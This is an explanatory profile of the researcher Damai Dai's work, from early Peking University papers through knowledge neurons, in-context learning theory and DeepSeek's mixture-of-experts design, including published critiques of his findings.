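# Damai Dai's research career, from Peking University to DeepSeek

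## Who Damai Dai is and his first research at Peking University (2017 to 2021)

Damai Dai (代达劢) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on the architecture of language models at DeepSeek, the AI company that the hedge fund High-Flyer launched in 2023. He is known mainly for two papers, both of which he wrote as first author. "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" was an early attempt to find where a language model stores a single fact. "DeepSeekMoE" described a design, also used in DeepSeek's later models, that lets a model have a very large number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) while using only a small part of them for each word. Before either paper, he spent several years at Peking University working on smaller problems, several of which were about how to get facts into a machine.

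### Transformers, neurons and experts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. Nearly all current models are Transformers. A Transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer changes every token's vector in two steps.

The attention step comes first, and it lets a token draw information from other tokens. From each token's vector the layer computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens around it, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values using those weights. With q for the query, k and v for the keys and values, and d for the length of the query, the result is

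output = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(q · kⱼ / √d) vⱼ

where softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. In "the cat that chased the dogs was tired", this is how the vector for "tired" can pick up the fact that the sentence is about a cat.

The feed-forward network then processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix W₁ to get a longer list of intermediate values, often four times the length of x, applies a simple nonlinear function f to each value, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂ to return to the original length. Leaving out constant terms, FFN(x) = W₂ f(W₁x). Each intermediate unit is a neuron, and its value after f is its activation. One row of W₁ determines which inputs activate a neuron, and one column of W₂ determines what the neuron adds to the token's vector, so neurons are a natural place to look for stored facts.

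Feed-forward networks hold a large share of a Transformer's parameters, and widening them increases the computation needed for every token. A mixture of experts (MoE) allows a model to add parameters with a smaller increase in computation. It replaces one feed-forward network with many, called experts, and adds a small router that scores the experts for each token and runs only the best few. The tables in *A Survey on System and Architecture Optimization Techniques* give Mixtral-8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023, as a typical case, with eight experts in a layer and two running for each token. The model has 46.7 billion parameters, but each token uses less than a third of them. The parameters used for a token are called activated parameters, and they determine most of the computation.

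### Peking University, and how to read an author list

Dai took his doctorate at Peking University in 2024, according to KrASIA, which translated an article on DeepSeek's staff from the Chinese outlet 36Kr and misspelled him as "Dai Damei". His early papers give his address as the MOE Key Lab of Computational Linguistics in the university's School of EECS. (That MOE is the Ministry of Education. It has nothing to do with experts.)

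Tech Buzz China's *DAI Damai (代达劢)* (2026) names Zhifang Sui, a professor at the laboratory, as Dai's supervisor. The profile is not very reliable, since the quotation it attributes to Dai comes from an interview with the founder of an interior design group, but Dai's papers support it on this point. Sui is a co-author of 15 of the 21 papers on Dai's author page, *Damai Dai*, in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language processing. Baobao Chang, also of the laboratory, is a co-author of seven.

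Little other information is available, so this account relies heavily on author lists, whose conventions vary. On a university paper with five or six names, the person listed first usually led the work, and senior researchers tend to come last. A footnote can change how the order should be read. On a 2020 paper, for example, Dai and Jing Ren are listed first and second, but a footnote says they contributed equally.

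Dai's position in the author lists of DeepSeek's company reports can reflect alphabetical order rather than his contribution. The dblp bibliography page *Damai Dai* shows him fifth on "DeepSeek LLM" (2024), which lists names by surname from Bi to Zou. He is fourth on "Insights into DeepSeek-V3" (2025), which lists them by given name and places Damai just after Chong. His first place among the 17 names on "DeepSeekMoE" is better evidence of his contribution, because that list is not alphabetical.

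The same caution applies to the oldest paper under his name. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *FISF*, proposed a way to stream virtual-reality video over limited bandwidth by finding the spots viewers tend to look at and sending high resolution only there. The paper lists a Damai Dai of Peking University as second author but gives no department or email address for him. His papers from 2018 to 2020 all carry the same university email address, daidamai, and a single GitHub account hosts the code for his papers on story endings, relation extraction and knowledge neurons. Nothing comparable links him to the video paper, but it is probably his, since the name and university match and dblp lists it with his other work.

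### Live comments and story endings

The earliest work that is certainly his is *Live Video Comment Generation Based on Surrounding Frames and Live Comments* (Dai, 2018), a paper from August 2018 that he wrote alone. Chinese video sites let viewers post comments that move across the picture at the moment they refer to, and Dai trained a network to write such comments. The network encoded the nearby video frames and the nearby comments separately, and a gate weighted the two before a final part wrote the new comment. The data came from 40 videos of one animated series on Youku. Three human raters gave the network's comments 3.30 out of 5 overall, against 2.94 for the best alternative and 3.87 for real comments.

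Dai describes these scores as approaching human performance, which is generous. On relevance to the picture, his system scored 1.95, and even real comments scored only 2.60. He went through the real comments to find out why they scored so low, and about three quarters had nothing to do with the current frame because the viewers were just chatting.

Ma, Cui and colleagues (2018) expanded the project a month later in *LiveBot*. They collected 895,929 comments on 2,361 videos from another site, Bilibili, and tried a Transformer alongside an older kind of network. Dai is the third of five authors. The paper shares its human rating scheme and some passages with Dai's own earlier paper, so it seems to continue that work, now jointly with Microsoft Research Asia. Furu Wei, a co-author from that laboratory, later worked with Dai on knowledge neurons.

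Ma and colleagues tested their models by having each rank 100 candidate comments, a few genuine and the rest decoys. On the strictest score, which counts only genuine comments ranked first, the Transformer reached 18.01 percent, compared with 12.89 percent for the strongest older model.

Wu, Jones and Pitié (2020), in *Response to LiveBot*, ran the released code and got 5.81 instead of that figure. They found that the code sorted the candidates in the wrong order, and that it summed the error over all the words of a comment instead of averaging it, which favoured one-word comments. With both mistakes fixed, the score rose to 18.79. But 38 videos appeared more than once in the raw data, and some of them were in both the training set and the test set. After Wu and colleagues removed the duplicates and rebuilt the lists of decoys, the score was 15.50, so the method still works, but somewhat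 less well than first reported. Nothing links the faulty code to Dai in particular.

Research on the task continued after the dispute. *Semantic Frame Aggregation-based Transformer for Live Video Comment Generation* (2025) addresses it using 3.2 million comments from the streaming site Twitch.

In 2019 Dai was second author, after Fuli Luo, of a paper on controlling the sentiment of a story's ending, presented at ACL, the field's leading conference. No collection of stories had graded sentiment labels, so Luo, Dai and their co-authors built one component to estimate how positive or negative an existing ending is, and used its estimates to train another to write endings with a requested intensity. Luo and Sui later co-wrote "DeepSeekMoE" with Dai.

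### Facts kept outside the model

In 2020 Dai turned to knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph is a list of facts, each stored as a triplet of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (*Tenet*, director, Christopher Nolan). These lists always have gaps. To fill them, researchers train a vector for every entity and relation, then use the vectors to calculate which missing triplets are likely to be true. When someone adds a new film, it has no vector, and the standard solution is to retrain the vectors on the whole graph.

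Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Inductively Representing Out-of-Knowledge-Graph Entities by Optimal Estimation Under Translational Assumptions*, found a much cheaper remedy, and it is close to school algebra. They started from TransE, a widely used method that trains the vectors so that, for a true triplet, head plus relation roughly equals tail:

h + r = t

If the relation and the other entity already have vectors, the new entity's vector can be computed without further training, as h = t − r if it is the head or t = h + r if it is the tail.

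In an invented example with vectors of two numbers each, Nolan is (5, 2) and the relation "director" is (3, 1). Subtracting the relation from Nolan shows that *Tenet* should be at (2, 1). The film is also an action movie, and if "action" is (4, 4) and "genre" is (1, 3), the same subtraction puts *Tenet* at (3, 1). Each known fact yields one candidate, and the candidates differ slightly, so the method takes a weighted average. To test whether the film's language is English, a program adds the vector for "language" to the average and checks how close the result is to "English".

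The weights come in two versions, and the first depends on the query. For a query about language, a candidate gets more weight if its relation often occurs together with "language" on the same entities. If r₁ is the candidate's relation and r₂ is the query's relation, the weight is proportional to P(r₁|r₂) + P(r₂|r₁). The method calculates both probabilities by counting entities in the training graph. The second version ignores the query and gives more weight, on a logarithmic scale, to neighbours with many connections in the graph.

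In the title, "optimal" means only that no other vector fits a single triplet better, because the equation h + r = t has exactly one solution for h. The same holds for RotatE, which multiplies where TransE adds, and its solution is t multiplied by the inverse of r. The guarantee fails for methods such as TransH, which projects the vectors onto a plane before comparing them. Projection discards part of the vector, so many different heads fit equally well. The guarantee also doesn't cover the average, which will usually solve none of the equations exactly. TransE itself adds a further limit, because "directed by Nolan" gives the same candidate for every Nolan film, and only the other facts can distinguish the films.

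On the main test of filling gaps, where a program ranks possible answers, the TransE version ranked the right answer first 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 30.2 percent for the best earlier system, a neural network called LAN. The paper's other task was judging whether a triplet is true. LAN took about 15 times as long to train on this task, and the TransE version beat it on every dataset in the main results. The RotatE version tied with LAN once and lost to it once.

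Tests that Dai and colleagues ran on their own method show that its algebra alone is not enough to beat LAN. The method also needs plenty of facts about a new entity and a good way of weighing them. They used the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and falls as the answer moves down the list. The full method scored 0.462 and LAN 0.394. The new method's score dropped to 0.361 with equal weights for all candidates, and to 0.246 with only one known fact per new entity. The last result matters because a new entry in a real graph may well have few known facts.

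Regardless of its scores, a system like this stores its facts where anyone can read, correct or delete them, as with the triplet about *Tenet*.

### From documents to common sense

Dai's other 2020 paper, *Coarse-to-Fine Entity Representations for Document-level Relation Extraction* (Dai, Ren and colleagues, 2020), was about extracting the triplets that fill the graph from text. It dealt with facts that no single sentence states. In the paper's example, one sentence states that Benjamin Bossi is a member of the band Romeo Void, and another states that the band's "Never Say Never" came out on Columbia Records. Concluding that Bossi was signed to Columbia requires combining the two sentences, so a program that processes one sentence at a time cannot do it.

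Their system turns the document into a graph of words, with links for grammar, for neighbouring words and sentences, and for different mentions of the same person or thing. A coarse pass spreads information over the whole graph. A fine pass then follows the shortest paths between two names and learns which of those paths matter. The system uses both results to predict which relations hold between the names.

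The usual score for this task is F1, which combines the share of true relations a system finds with the share of its answers that are right. On DocRED, a large set of annotated Wikipedia documents, the system scored 61.28 when built on the language model BERT, about the same as the best rival's 61.24. It had a clear advantage on medical abstracts about chemicals and diseases. As expected, the gain there was largest on relations that cross sentences, where it scored 57.8 against 53.1. The paper was not published at a conference until 2023.

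Dai also helped Hua Zheng, his co-author on the knowledge-graph paper, with several 2021 papers on how Chinese words are built. For example, the word for peach blossom joins "peach" and "flower", with the first part modifying the second. Zheng, Dai and their co-authors found that giving a model explicit information about this structure helped it write dictionary definitions. A related paper used the same kind of knowledge to tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word.

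"Incorporating Connections Beyond Knowledge Embeddings", which Dai wrote as first author with Zheng, Sui and Chang, appeared in March 2021. It proposes an add-on module for commonsense reasoning in programs that answer questions about a text, again using outside knowledge. In April he posted the first version of "Knowledge Neurons", which looks for facts that a model has already absorbed from its training text.

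## How language models store facts and learn from examples (2021 to 2023)

Dai wrote *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) during an internship at Microsoft Research, according to a footnote that gives no dates. The paper lists both Peking University and Microsoft Research as his address. His co-authors included Sui and Chang, as well as Li Dong, Yaru Hao and Furu Wei of Microsoft. Hao, Dong and Wei had recently helped develop a way to trace a Transformer's output back through its attention, and Dai adapted the idea to feed-forward networks. ACL published the paper in 2022. The same collaboration also produced StableMoE, on mixture-of-experts models, and a paper on how models learn from examples in a prompt.

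### Finding the neurons behind a fact

The experiments used BERT, a Transformer that fills in blanks in text. Given "The capital of Ireland is __", it should rank Dublin as the most likely word. Earlier researchers had used such prompts to measure how many facts BERT could supply. Dai wanted to know which of its neurons were responsible for a given answer. The version he used has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, nearly 37,000 in total.

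Dai started from a 2020 proposal by Mor Geva and co-authors that a feed-forward network works like a memory of keys and values. Each row of the first matrix, W₁, is a key that sets one neuron's activation, and the corresponding column of W₂ is the value that the neuron adds in proportion to that activation. Apart from the nonlinear function, this is the same calculation as attention. If the comparison to memory holds, a fact about Dublin might depend on a handful of these pairs.

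To find them, Dai and his co-authors gave each neuron a score. Let P(w) be the probability that BERT assigns to the right answer when a researcher fixes one neuron's activation at w, and let w̄ be the activation the neuron normally has for that prompt. The score is

Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

where P′ is the gradient, or how fast the probability changes as the activation changes. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the gradients along the way. The gradient at the normal value alone could mislead, because the probability may have levelled off by then even if the neuron contributed a lot earlier. In practice the program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 steps.

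Since only one neuron changes, the exact score is P(w̄) − P(0). In an invented example, if Dublin has a probability of 0.50 normally and 0.42 with the neuron set to zero, the neuron's score is 0.08.

A neuron can also score highly because it responds to the wording of the prompt. So the team took several phrasings of each fact and, for each phrasing, kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that appeared for at least about 70 percent of the phrasings, adjusting that percentage for each relation until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The final average of 4.13 is largely a result of these settings, so it is not evidence that BERT needs only four neurons for a fact.

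### What the neurons do

The data came from ParaRel, a collection of prompt templates written by experts. It supplied 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts, covering 34 relations such as "capital" and "place of birth". As a baseline, Dai and his co-authors ran the same procedure with each neuron's plain activation as its score. The neurons it found were much less specific. Two facts with different relations shared an average of 1.92 baseline neurons, compared with 0.09 knowledge neurons.

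Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03 percent on average, so a probability of 0.40 would fall to about 0.28. Doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 percent. With the baseline neurons, zeroing lowered the probability by 1.47 percent and doubling lowered it by 1.27 percent. The result for zeroing is not very surprising, because the score already measures how much the probability falls when a neuron goes to zero.

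In a more informative test, the team collected new text from the web that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and hid the second half. Knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these passages, compared with 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the first half and had random words hidden. The choice of hidden word could explain some of this gap, but individual examples suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. The neurons for Ireland's capital were most active on sentences that called Dublin the capital and much less active on one that called it an iconic destination.

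The team also tried to change facts directly. They subtracted the old answer's vector from the values of the fact's neurons and added eight times the new answer's vector. BERT stopped giving the old answer in 48.5 percent of cases, and the new answer came first in 34.4 percent. When they made the same edit to random neurons, the new answer never came first.

To erase a whole relation, they set the values of its 20 most common knowledge neurons to zero. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A perplexity of 28 means that the model is about as uncertain as if 28 words were equally likely. Erasing places of birth raised perplexity for that relation from 1,450 to 2,996, and for other relations by only 1.1 percent. But the starting figure of 1,450 suggests that BERT had stored few birthplaces to begin with. For country of citizenship, where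 perplexity started at 28, erasure raised it by only 36.7 percent.

Dai and colleagues call these edits a proof of concept. They also note that they tested only blanks with one-word answers and did not study how knowledge neurons interact or whether a model can use the stored facts for reasoning.

### Do the neurons hold knowledge?

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues applied Dai's search to grammar. They used pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses", and looked for neurons that helped BERT choose the right one. They found one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". When they set the plural neuron to zero, other plural words such as "both" and "several" also became less likely, although they had not used those words in the search.

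The word "scattered" did too, although it only usually comes before plural nouns, and grammar also allows "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule about grammatical number. If the same search finds neurons for both facts and habits of wording, its success with facts doesn't show that the neurons contain knowledge.

The edits were also weak. Setting the neurons to zero changed BERT's choice in at most 5.2 percent of the grammar tests. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and co-authors in which edits to knowledge neurons worked 1.66 to 47.86 percent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

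They then tested ROME, a stronger editing method that Kevin Meng and co-authors published in 2022. It nearly always produced the new answer to the original prompt, but the change did not carry over to related prompts. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. That test is harsh because Rome really is the capital of Italy, but ROME also failed a fairer test. After an edit that made the model send people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist.

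Niu and colleagues call the idea that feed-forward networks store facts "at best, an oversimplification", and say that the networks store patterns of word use. This is a strong objection to the claim that a fact sits in four neurons, where someone can replace it, but a weaker one to the narrower finding that a few neurons can noticeably raise the probability of a particular answer, because their own experiments found the same thing for grammar. Whether such a pattern counts as "knowledge" is partly a matter of definition, but anyone who wants to correct a model needs the correction to hold when a word is replaced by a synonym.

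Researchers were still using the concept in 2025, when Sato and Takagi looked for knowledge neurons in MiniGPT-4, a model that describes pictures (*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*). They removed an object from a photograph, noted which neurons became less active, and filtered those neurons by gradient. Adding noise to the remaining neurons often removed the object from the caption. In one case, the model described a bear as a large, dark-haired man. This shows that such neurons matter in a newer kind of model, but it doesn't resolve the objection about synonyms.

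### Adding memory for facts

If feed-forward networks act as memories, adding more keys and values should allow a model to hold more facts. Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers*, a joint project of Peking University and the search company Baidu. They added 3,072 neurons to one layer of T5, a Transformer that generates text. They then kept the rest of the model fixed while training the new neurons on Wikipedia passages with a name or date hidden.

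The addition had 5 million parameters, compared with 220 million in the original model. On questions the model had to answer without looking anything up, its average score rose from 20.0 to 23.2 percent. A version of T5 with 770 million parameters scored 21.7 percent. This comparison favours the new method, because the team had chosen Wikipedia pages related to the questions in each dataset. Training the whole model on the same passages is a fairer comparison. It raised the score to 23.3 percent but damaged the model's summaries and translations, which the separate memory left intact.

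The new memory was also easy to edit. Changing a single value vector made the model give the dataset's answer in 98.5 percent of 67 trials, and changed 2.7 percent of unrelated answers. The dataset's answer was not always an improvement. For example, one edit changed the model's answer to "What places make up New England?" from Maine to Europe.

Two months later came CaliNet, which aimed to correct facts a model had wrong. Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, list Dai and Qingxiu Dong, a fellow researcher at Peking University, as equal contributors. They first needed a way to detect errors. Checking whether the right answer comes first is unfair when a question has several right answers, and a model may also favour a word just because it often appears near the subject. So they compared the answer's probability after a true statement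 with its average probability after false ones:

score = P(answer | true relation) / average P(answer | false relation)

leaving out a small smoothing term. A score below 1 counts as an error. For example, T5 correctly completed a sentence that the philosopher Adi Shankara "is affiliated with" the Hindu religion. But it gave "Hindu" a slightly higher probability on average when the sentence had a false relation, such as "is against", so the score was 0.98.

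By this measure, T5 got 48.1 percent of a sample of 100 facts wrong. CaliNet added 64 neurons and trained them on paraphrases of the correct facts, which reduced the figure to 17.09 percent. But the corrections transferred poorly to ordinary questions. CaliNet targeted 81 questions in one dataset that the original model had answered wrongly, and the corrected model answered 10.77 percent of them exactly right. Its score on the whole dataset rose only from 29.94 to 30.06 percent.

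Dai's later work at DeepSeek on conditional memory also uses a separate memory, a large table where the model looks up stored vectors.

### Learning from examples as a hidden form of training

In-context learning lets a large model pick up a task from examples in its prompt, even though its parameters don't change. Given a few film reviews labelled positive or negative, for instance, the model can often label the next one correctly. Fine-tuning, the usual way to teach a model a new task, changes the parameters by gradient descent, which measures the model's error on an example and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it.

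Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that the two are closely related. Their argument starts with a single layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W. When gradient descent trains this layer on an example x′ᵢ, it adds a matrix eᵢx′ᵢᵀ to W, where eᵢ is the error signal at the layer's output, multiplied by the negative of the step size. After several examples, the layer's output is

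(W + Σᵢ eᵢx′ᵢᵀ) x = Wx + Σᵢ eᵢ (x′ᵢ · x)

The last term has the form of attention without the softmax. The current input x is the query, the earlier inputs x′ᵢ are the keys and the error signals eᵢ are the values.

The same algebra works in reverse. Suppose that the examples in a prompt supply keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, and that a later token has the query q. Without softmax and scaling, their contribution to attention is

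Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

so the examples have the same effect as adding the matrix ΔW = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ to the layer's parameters.

If an example has the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 1), and the query is (2, 1), attention computes the match between key and query as 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2, then multiplies the value by 2 to get (0, 2). The other route multiplies the value by the key first, which gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Multiplying this matrix by the query gives 0 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 0 and 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2, so the result is also (0, 2).

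The match is exact, but it holds for any keys and values, including random ones, so it proves less than it may seem to. In gradient descent, eᵢ comes from an actual error, whereas in attention, vᵢ is a value the layer computes from a token, and the algebra doesn't make it a gradient. Dai and his co-authors treat it as a "meta-gradient" by analogy. They also acknowledge that ordinary attention, with its softmax, may be more complex. The claim about real models therefore depends on experiments.

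### The comparison with fine-tuning

The experiments tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification tasks. Each model received up to 32 examples, either in the prompt or as training data. To make the comparison as close as possible, fine-tuning changed only the matrices that produce keys and values, and it used each example once, in the same order as in the prompt.

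When fine-tuning corrected a mistake the model had made without examples, in-context learning usually corrected it too, in 85.56 percent of cases for the smaller model. On one sentiment task, however, this overlap was no more than in-context learning's general accuracy would suggest. It was right 92.7 percent of the time overall and on 91.84 percent of the mistakes that fine-tuning had corrected. Fine-tuning reached only 73.9 percent on that task, barely above the 70.5 percent the model scored without examples. If in-context learning and fine-tuning were versions of the same process, their accuracies should be closer.

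Dai and his co-authors also compared how in-context learning and fine-tuning changed the output of attention in each layer. For the smaller model, the directions of the two changes had an average similarity of 0.186, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions give about 0. The rankings of the example tokens by attention were also somewhat similar under the two methods, with a correlation of 0.193.

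Finally, they borrowed momentum, a technique from gradient descent that carries part of earlier updates forward. They added a fading sum of earlier value vectors to attention and trained a small model with it. Average accuracy on in-context tasks rose from 51.9 to 54.7 percent. The result is useful if it holds for larger models, but it is weak support for the theory because the change also gives recent tokens more weight, which they note is known to help language models.

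### The objections

In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the similarity measurements and added an untrained model for comparison. An untrained model cannot learn in context, so it should score low. But on a sentiment task called MR, it scored 0.18 and the trained model scored 0.17. The trained model did better on only one of the five tasks.

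Deutch and colleagues also found a flaw in the measure. Dai and his co-authors had scaled each output vector to the same length before calculating the changes, which leaves part of the original output in both changes and makes them look alike. Deutch's team showed that two unrelated random changes can score 0.25 this way if they are large enough. Without the scaling, the average similarity for the smaller model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

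Deutch and colleagues also object that a layer receives information only from earlier layers during in-context learning, while its update in ordinary gradient descent also depends on later layers, because the error signal travels backwards from the output. When they tried a version of gradient descent that trains each layer on its own prediction, without this backward signal, the similarity rose to 0.167. This leaves some room for a weaker version of Dai's idea.

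In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued that in-context learning cannot be the same as standard gradient descent, mainly because it is very sensitive to the order of the examples. Order makes no difference to standard gradient descent, which averages the error over all the examples.

This reply to Dai is incomplete, because his fine-tuning used the examples one at a time, and order can matter then. Shen and colleagues tested this case by giving LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta, eight news examples in ten different orders. In-context learning was still much more sensitive to order than one-at-a-time training. They also compared the words that each method made most likely. The results of in-context learning under different orders were closer to each other than to those of fine-tuning. But they trained for 200 passes over the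 examples, while Dai had used one, so they did not test his exact setup.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. That seems right for the general idea, but the evidence in Dai's paper has not held up well, mainly because of the untrained model. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) has since proposed that Transformers may learn to classify from examples by kernel gradient descent, a variant that compares examples using a nonlinear measure of similarity.

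Dai was also the third of eight authors on *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which gave a simpler account of in-context learning. It found that in a prompt of labelled examples, label words such as "positive" collect information from the text before them in the model's early layers, and the later layers use those words to make the prediction. Cutting the label words off from the preceding text changed the model's answers a great deal when done in the first five layers, but very little when done in the last five. Storing only the label words' internal vectors, instead of the full examples, made the model 1.8 times as fast with a small loss of accuracy. The paper won the Best Long Paper award at EMNLP 2023, a major conference on language processing, according to a DataFunTalk article also titled *Label Words are Anchors*. Deli Chen, one of Dai's co-authors, already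 gave an email address at DeepSeek.

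## Mixture-of-experts models, from Microsoft Research Asia to DeepSeek (2022 to 2024)

In April 2022 Dai and his colleagues at Microsoft posted two papers about how routers assign tokens to experts in mixture-of-experts models. According to footnotes in both papers, he did the work as an intern. The models were small by later standards and mostly sent each token to a single expert.

### Routing that keeps changing

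A router learns at the same time as the experts, so the expert it chooses for a given token can change during training. In *StableMoE*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) called this routing fluctuation and argued that it wastes training. For example, if a token goes to expert 3 for the first half of training and to expert 7 afterwards, expert 3 has used some of its capacity on that token, but the finished model will only use expert 7 for it.

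They measured the problem in BASE Layer, an earlier design. Halfway through training, 29.1 percent of tokens had not yet settled on their final expert, and 15.4 percent still had not after 80 percent of the training steps.

StableMoE splits training into two stages. In the first, the router learns in the usual way, with an extra term in the training objective that lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of idle ones. Meanwhile, a much simpler router learns to imitate it from the token alone. In the second stage, the simpler router replaces the first and stays fixed, so each token keeps the same expert for the rest of training and in the finished model. For language modelling, the first stage took 6,000 of the 60,000 steps.

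The smaller StableMoE model reached a perplexity of 18.93 on test text, compared with 19.20 for Google's Switch Transformer and 19.69 for BASE Layer. An ordinary Transformer with as many parameters did better, at 17.63, but needed almost four times the computation.

Freezing the router, StableMoE's second stage, explains only part of its gain over Switch Transformer. On validation text, Switch Transformer scored 19.79 (lower is better), StableMoE without the second stage 19.48, and the full method 19.28. Hash Layer, which assigns tokens to experts by a fixed random table, had a test score only 0.32 worse than StableMoE's. In these models, a well-chosen assignment improved the score surprisingly little over a fixed arbitrary one.

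Dai and colleagues also listed the tokens that each expert received most often. One expert got adjectives, another got conjunctions, and a third got nouns such as "government" and "country". Most groups shared a type of word rather than a topic, as one would expect from a router that ignores context.

### Token vectors that cluster around experts

The second paper was Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, with Dai as fourth author. It starts from the usual way to score an expert, which is to multiply the token's vector h by a vector eᵢ that represents expert i:

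sᵢ = h · eᵢ

During training, the error signal reaches h both through the expert's output and through this score. The part that comes through the score is always a combination of the expert vectors, c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + c_N e_N. The main models had 32 experts and token vectors of 768 numbers, so these combinations could cover at most 32 of the 768 dimensions. This part of the signal pushes token vectors towards a small region around the experts, and tokens that share an expert become more alike. Chi and colleagues called this representation collapse. The collapse is only a tendency, because the signal through the expert's output isn't restricted this way.

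Their router first uses a matrix W to shrink the token's vector to 16 numbers. It then compares directions only:

sᵢ = (Wh · eᵢ) / (|Wh| |eᵢ|)

Dividing by the lengths stops an expert from attracting tokens just because its vector is long. After training on text in 94 languages, the model averaged 65.3 on seven tasks, compared with 63.8 for a standard mixture of experts and 61.4 for an ordinary Transformer.

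The argument about dimensions doesn't fully explain this improvement, because the new router's signal to h passes through W and so covers at most 16 dimensions at any moment, fewer than before. Chi and colleagues give a further reason, that W keeps the token's vector from interacting directly with the expert vectors. In their tests, the two changes worked only together. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the full method scored 72.2 percent. Removing either change gave about 71.5, no better than removing both.

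*On the Role of Discrete Representation in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2024) returned to the question. In its language-modelling test, the expert vectors settled after about 10,000 steps while the inputs to the experts kept moving further apart, so the pull towards the experts doesn't always bring the inputs closer together.

### The move to DeepSeek

The affiliations on Dai's papers suggest that he moved to DeepSeek around the turn of 2024. *Math-Shepherd*, a December 2023 paper on scoring each step of a model's solution to a maths problem, lists him only under Peking University, though it identifies another author, Peiyi Wang, as a DeepSeek intern. DeepSeek's January 2024 report, *DeepSeek LLM*, includes Dai as an author. *DeepSeekMoE*, from the same month, lists him under both DeepSeek and Peking University and gives a university email address for him.

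Dai's name has an asterisk on "DeepSeekMoE", which very likely marks him as an intern. The only other authors with one, Chenggang Zhao and Xingkai Yu, also list both DeepSeek and a university. Dai received his doctorate in 2024, so he was probably still a student when he led the work. He had probably started before January, since the project involved training a 16-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens. By August 2024 his papers listed DeepSeek as his only affiliation and gave a company email address.

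### Smaller experts, and experts for every token

*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) begins with two weaknesses of earlier designs. With only 8 or 16 experts in a layer, each expert has to handle many unrelated kinds of text. Also, if every kind of text needs some of the same basic knowledge, several experts will each learn it separately.

For the first problem, they split each of the N experts into m smaller ones, each with 1/m as many neurons. The router then chooses mK experts per token instead of K. The number of expert parameters and the computation in the experts stay the same.

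In their example, a layer has 16 experts and the router chooses 2. The number of possible pairs is

(16 × 15) / (2 × 1) = 120

Splitting each expert into four gives 64 experts, of which the router chooses 8:

(64 × 63 × 62 × 61 × 60 × 59 × 58 × 57) / (8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 4,426,165,368

Running eight quarter-size experts takes as much computation as running two full-size ones, but the router can now combine pieces that were previously grouped together in a single expert. The huge number of possible combinations doesn't measure quality, since a trained router may use only a small fraction of them.

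For the second problem, they set aside Kₛ of the small experts as shared experts, which process every token. The router chooses fewer of the others to compensate. For a token's vector u, the layer's output is

u + Σ FFNₛ(u) + Σ gᵢ FFNᵢ(u)

where the first sum covers the shared experts and the second covers the mK − Kₛ experts that the router chose. The weight gᵢ comes from applying softmax to the scores u · eᵢ. With one shared expert in the example, the router chooses 7 of the remaining 63, which leaves 553,270,671 combinations.

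Dai and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Rajbhandari and co-authors with the prototype of the shared expert. They say Rajbhandari's group had engineering reasons for it.

### How well the design worked

The first comparison used models with 2 billion parameters, about 0.3 billion of them active for each token, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. DeepSeekMoE was compared mainly with GShard, a Google design that uses 2 of 16 experts. DeepSeekMoE's loss on test text, a measure of prediction error, was 1.808, compared with 1.867 for GShard. It answered 16.6 percent of TriviaQA's quiz questions correctly, while GShard answered 10.2 percent.

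GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large to match that loss. A model that ran all its experts for every token reached 1.806, which is barely better, and used almost six times the computation. Dai and colleagues treat that model's performance as the upper limit for a mixture of experts of this size. Nearly reaching it is impressive, but they claim this only for models of about 2 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens.

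They then trained a model with 16.4 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active. Each layer had 2 shared experts and 64 others, of which the router chose 6. The fairest comparison is with DeepSeek 7B, an ordinary Transformer trained on the same two trillion tokens. The new model needed 40.5 percent as much computation and did about as well overall. It scored higher than DeepSeek 7B on TriviaQA (64.8 percent to 59.7) but lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects (45.0 percent to 48.2).

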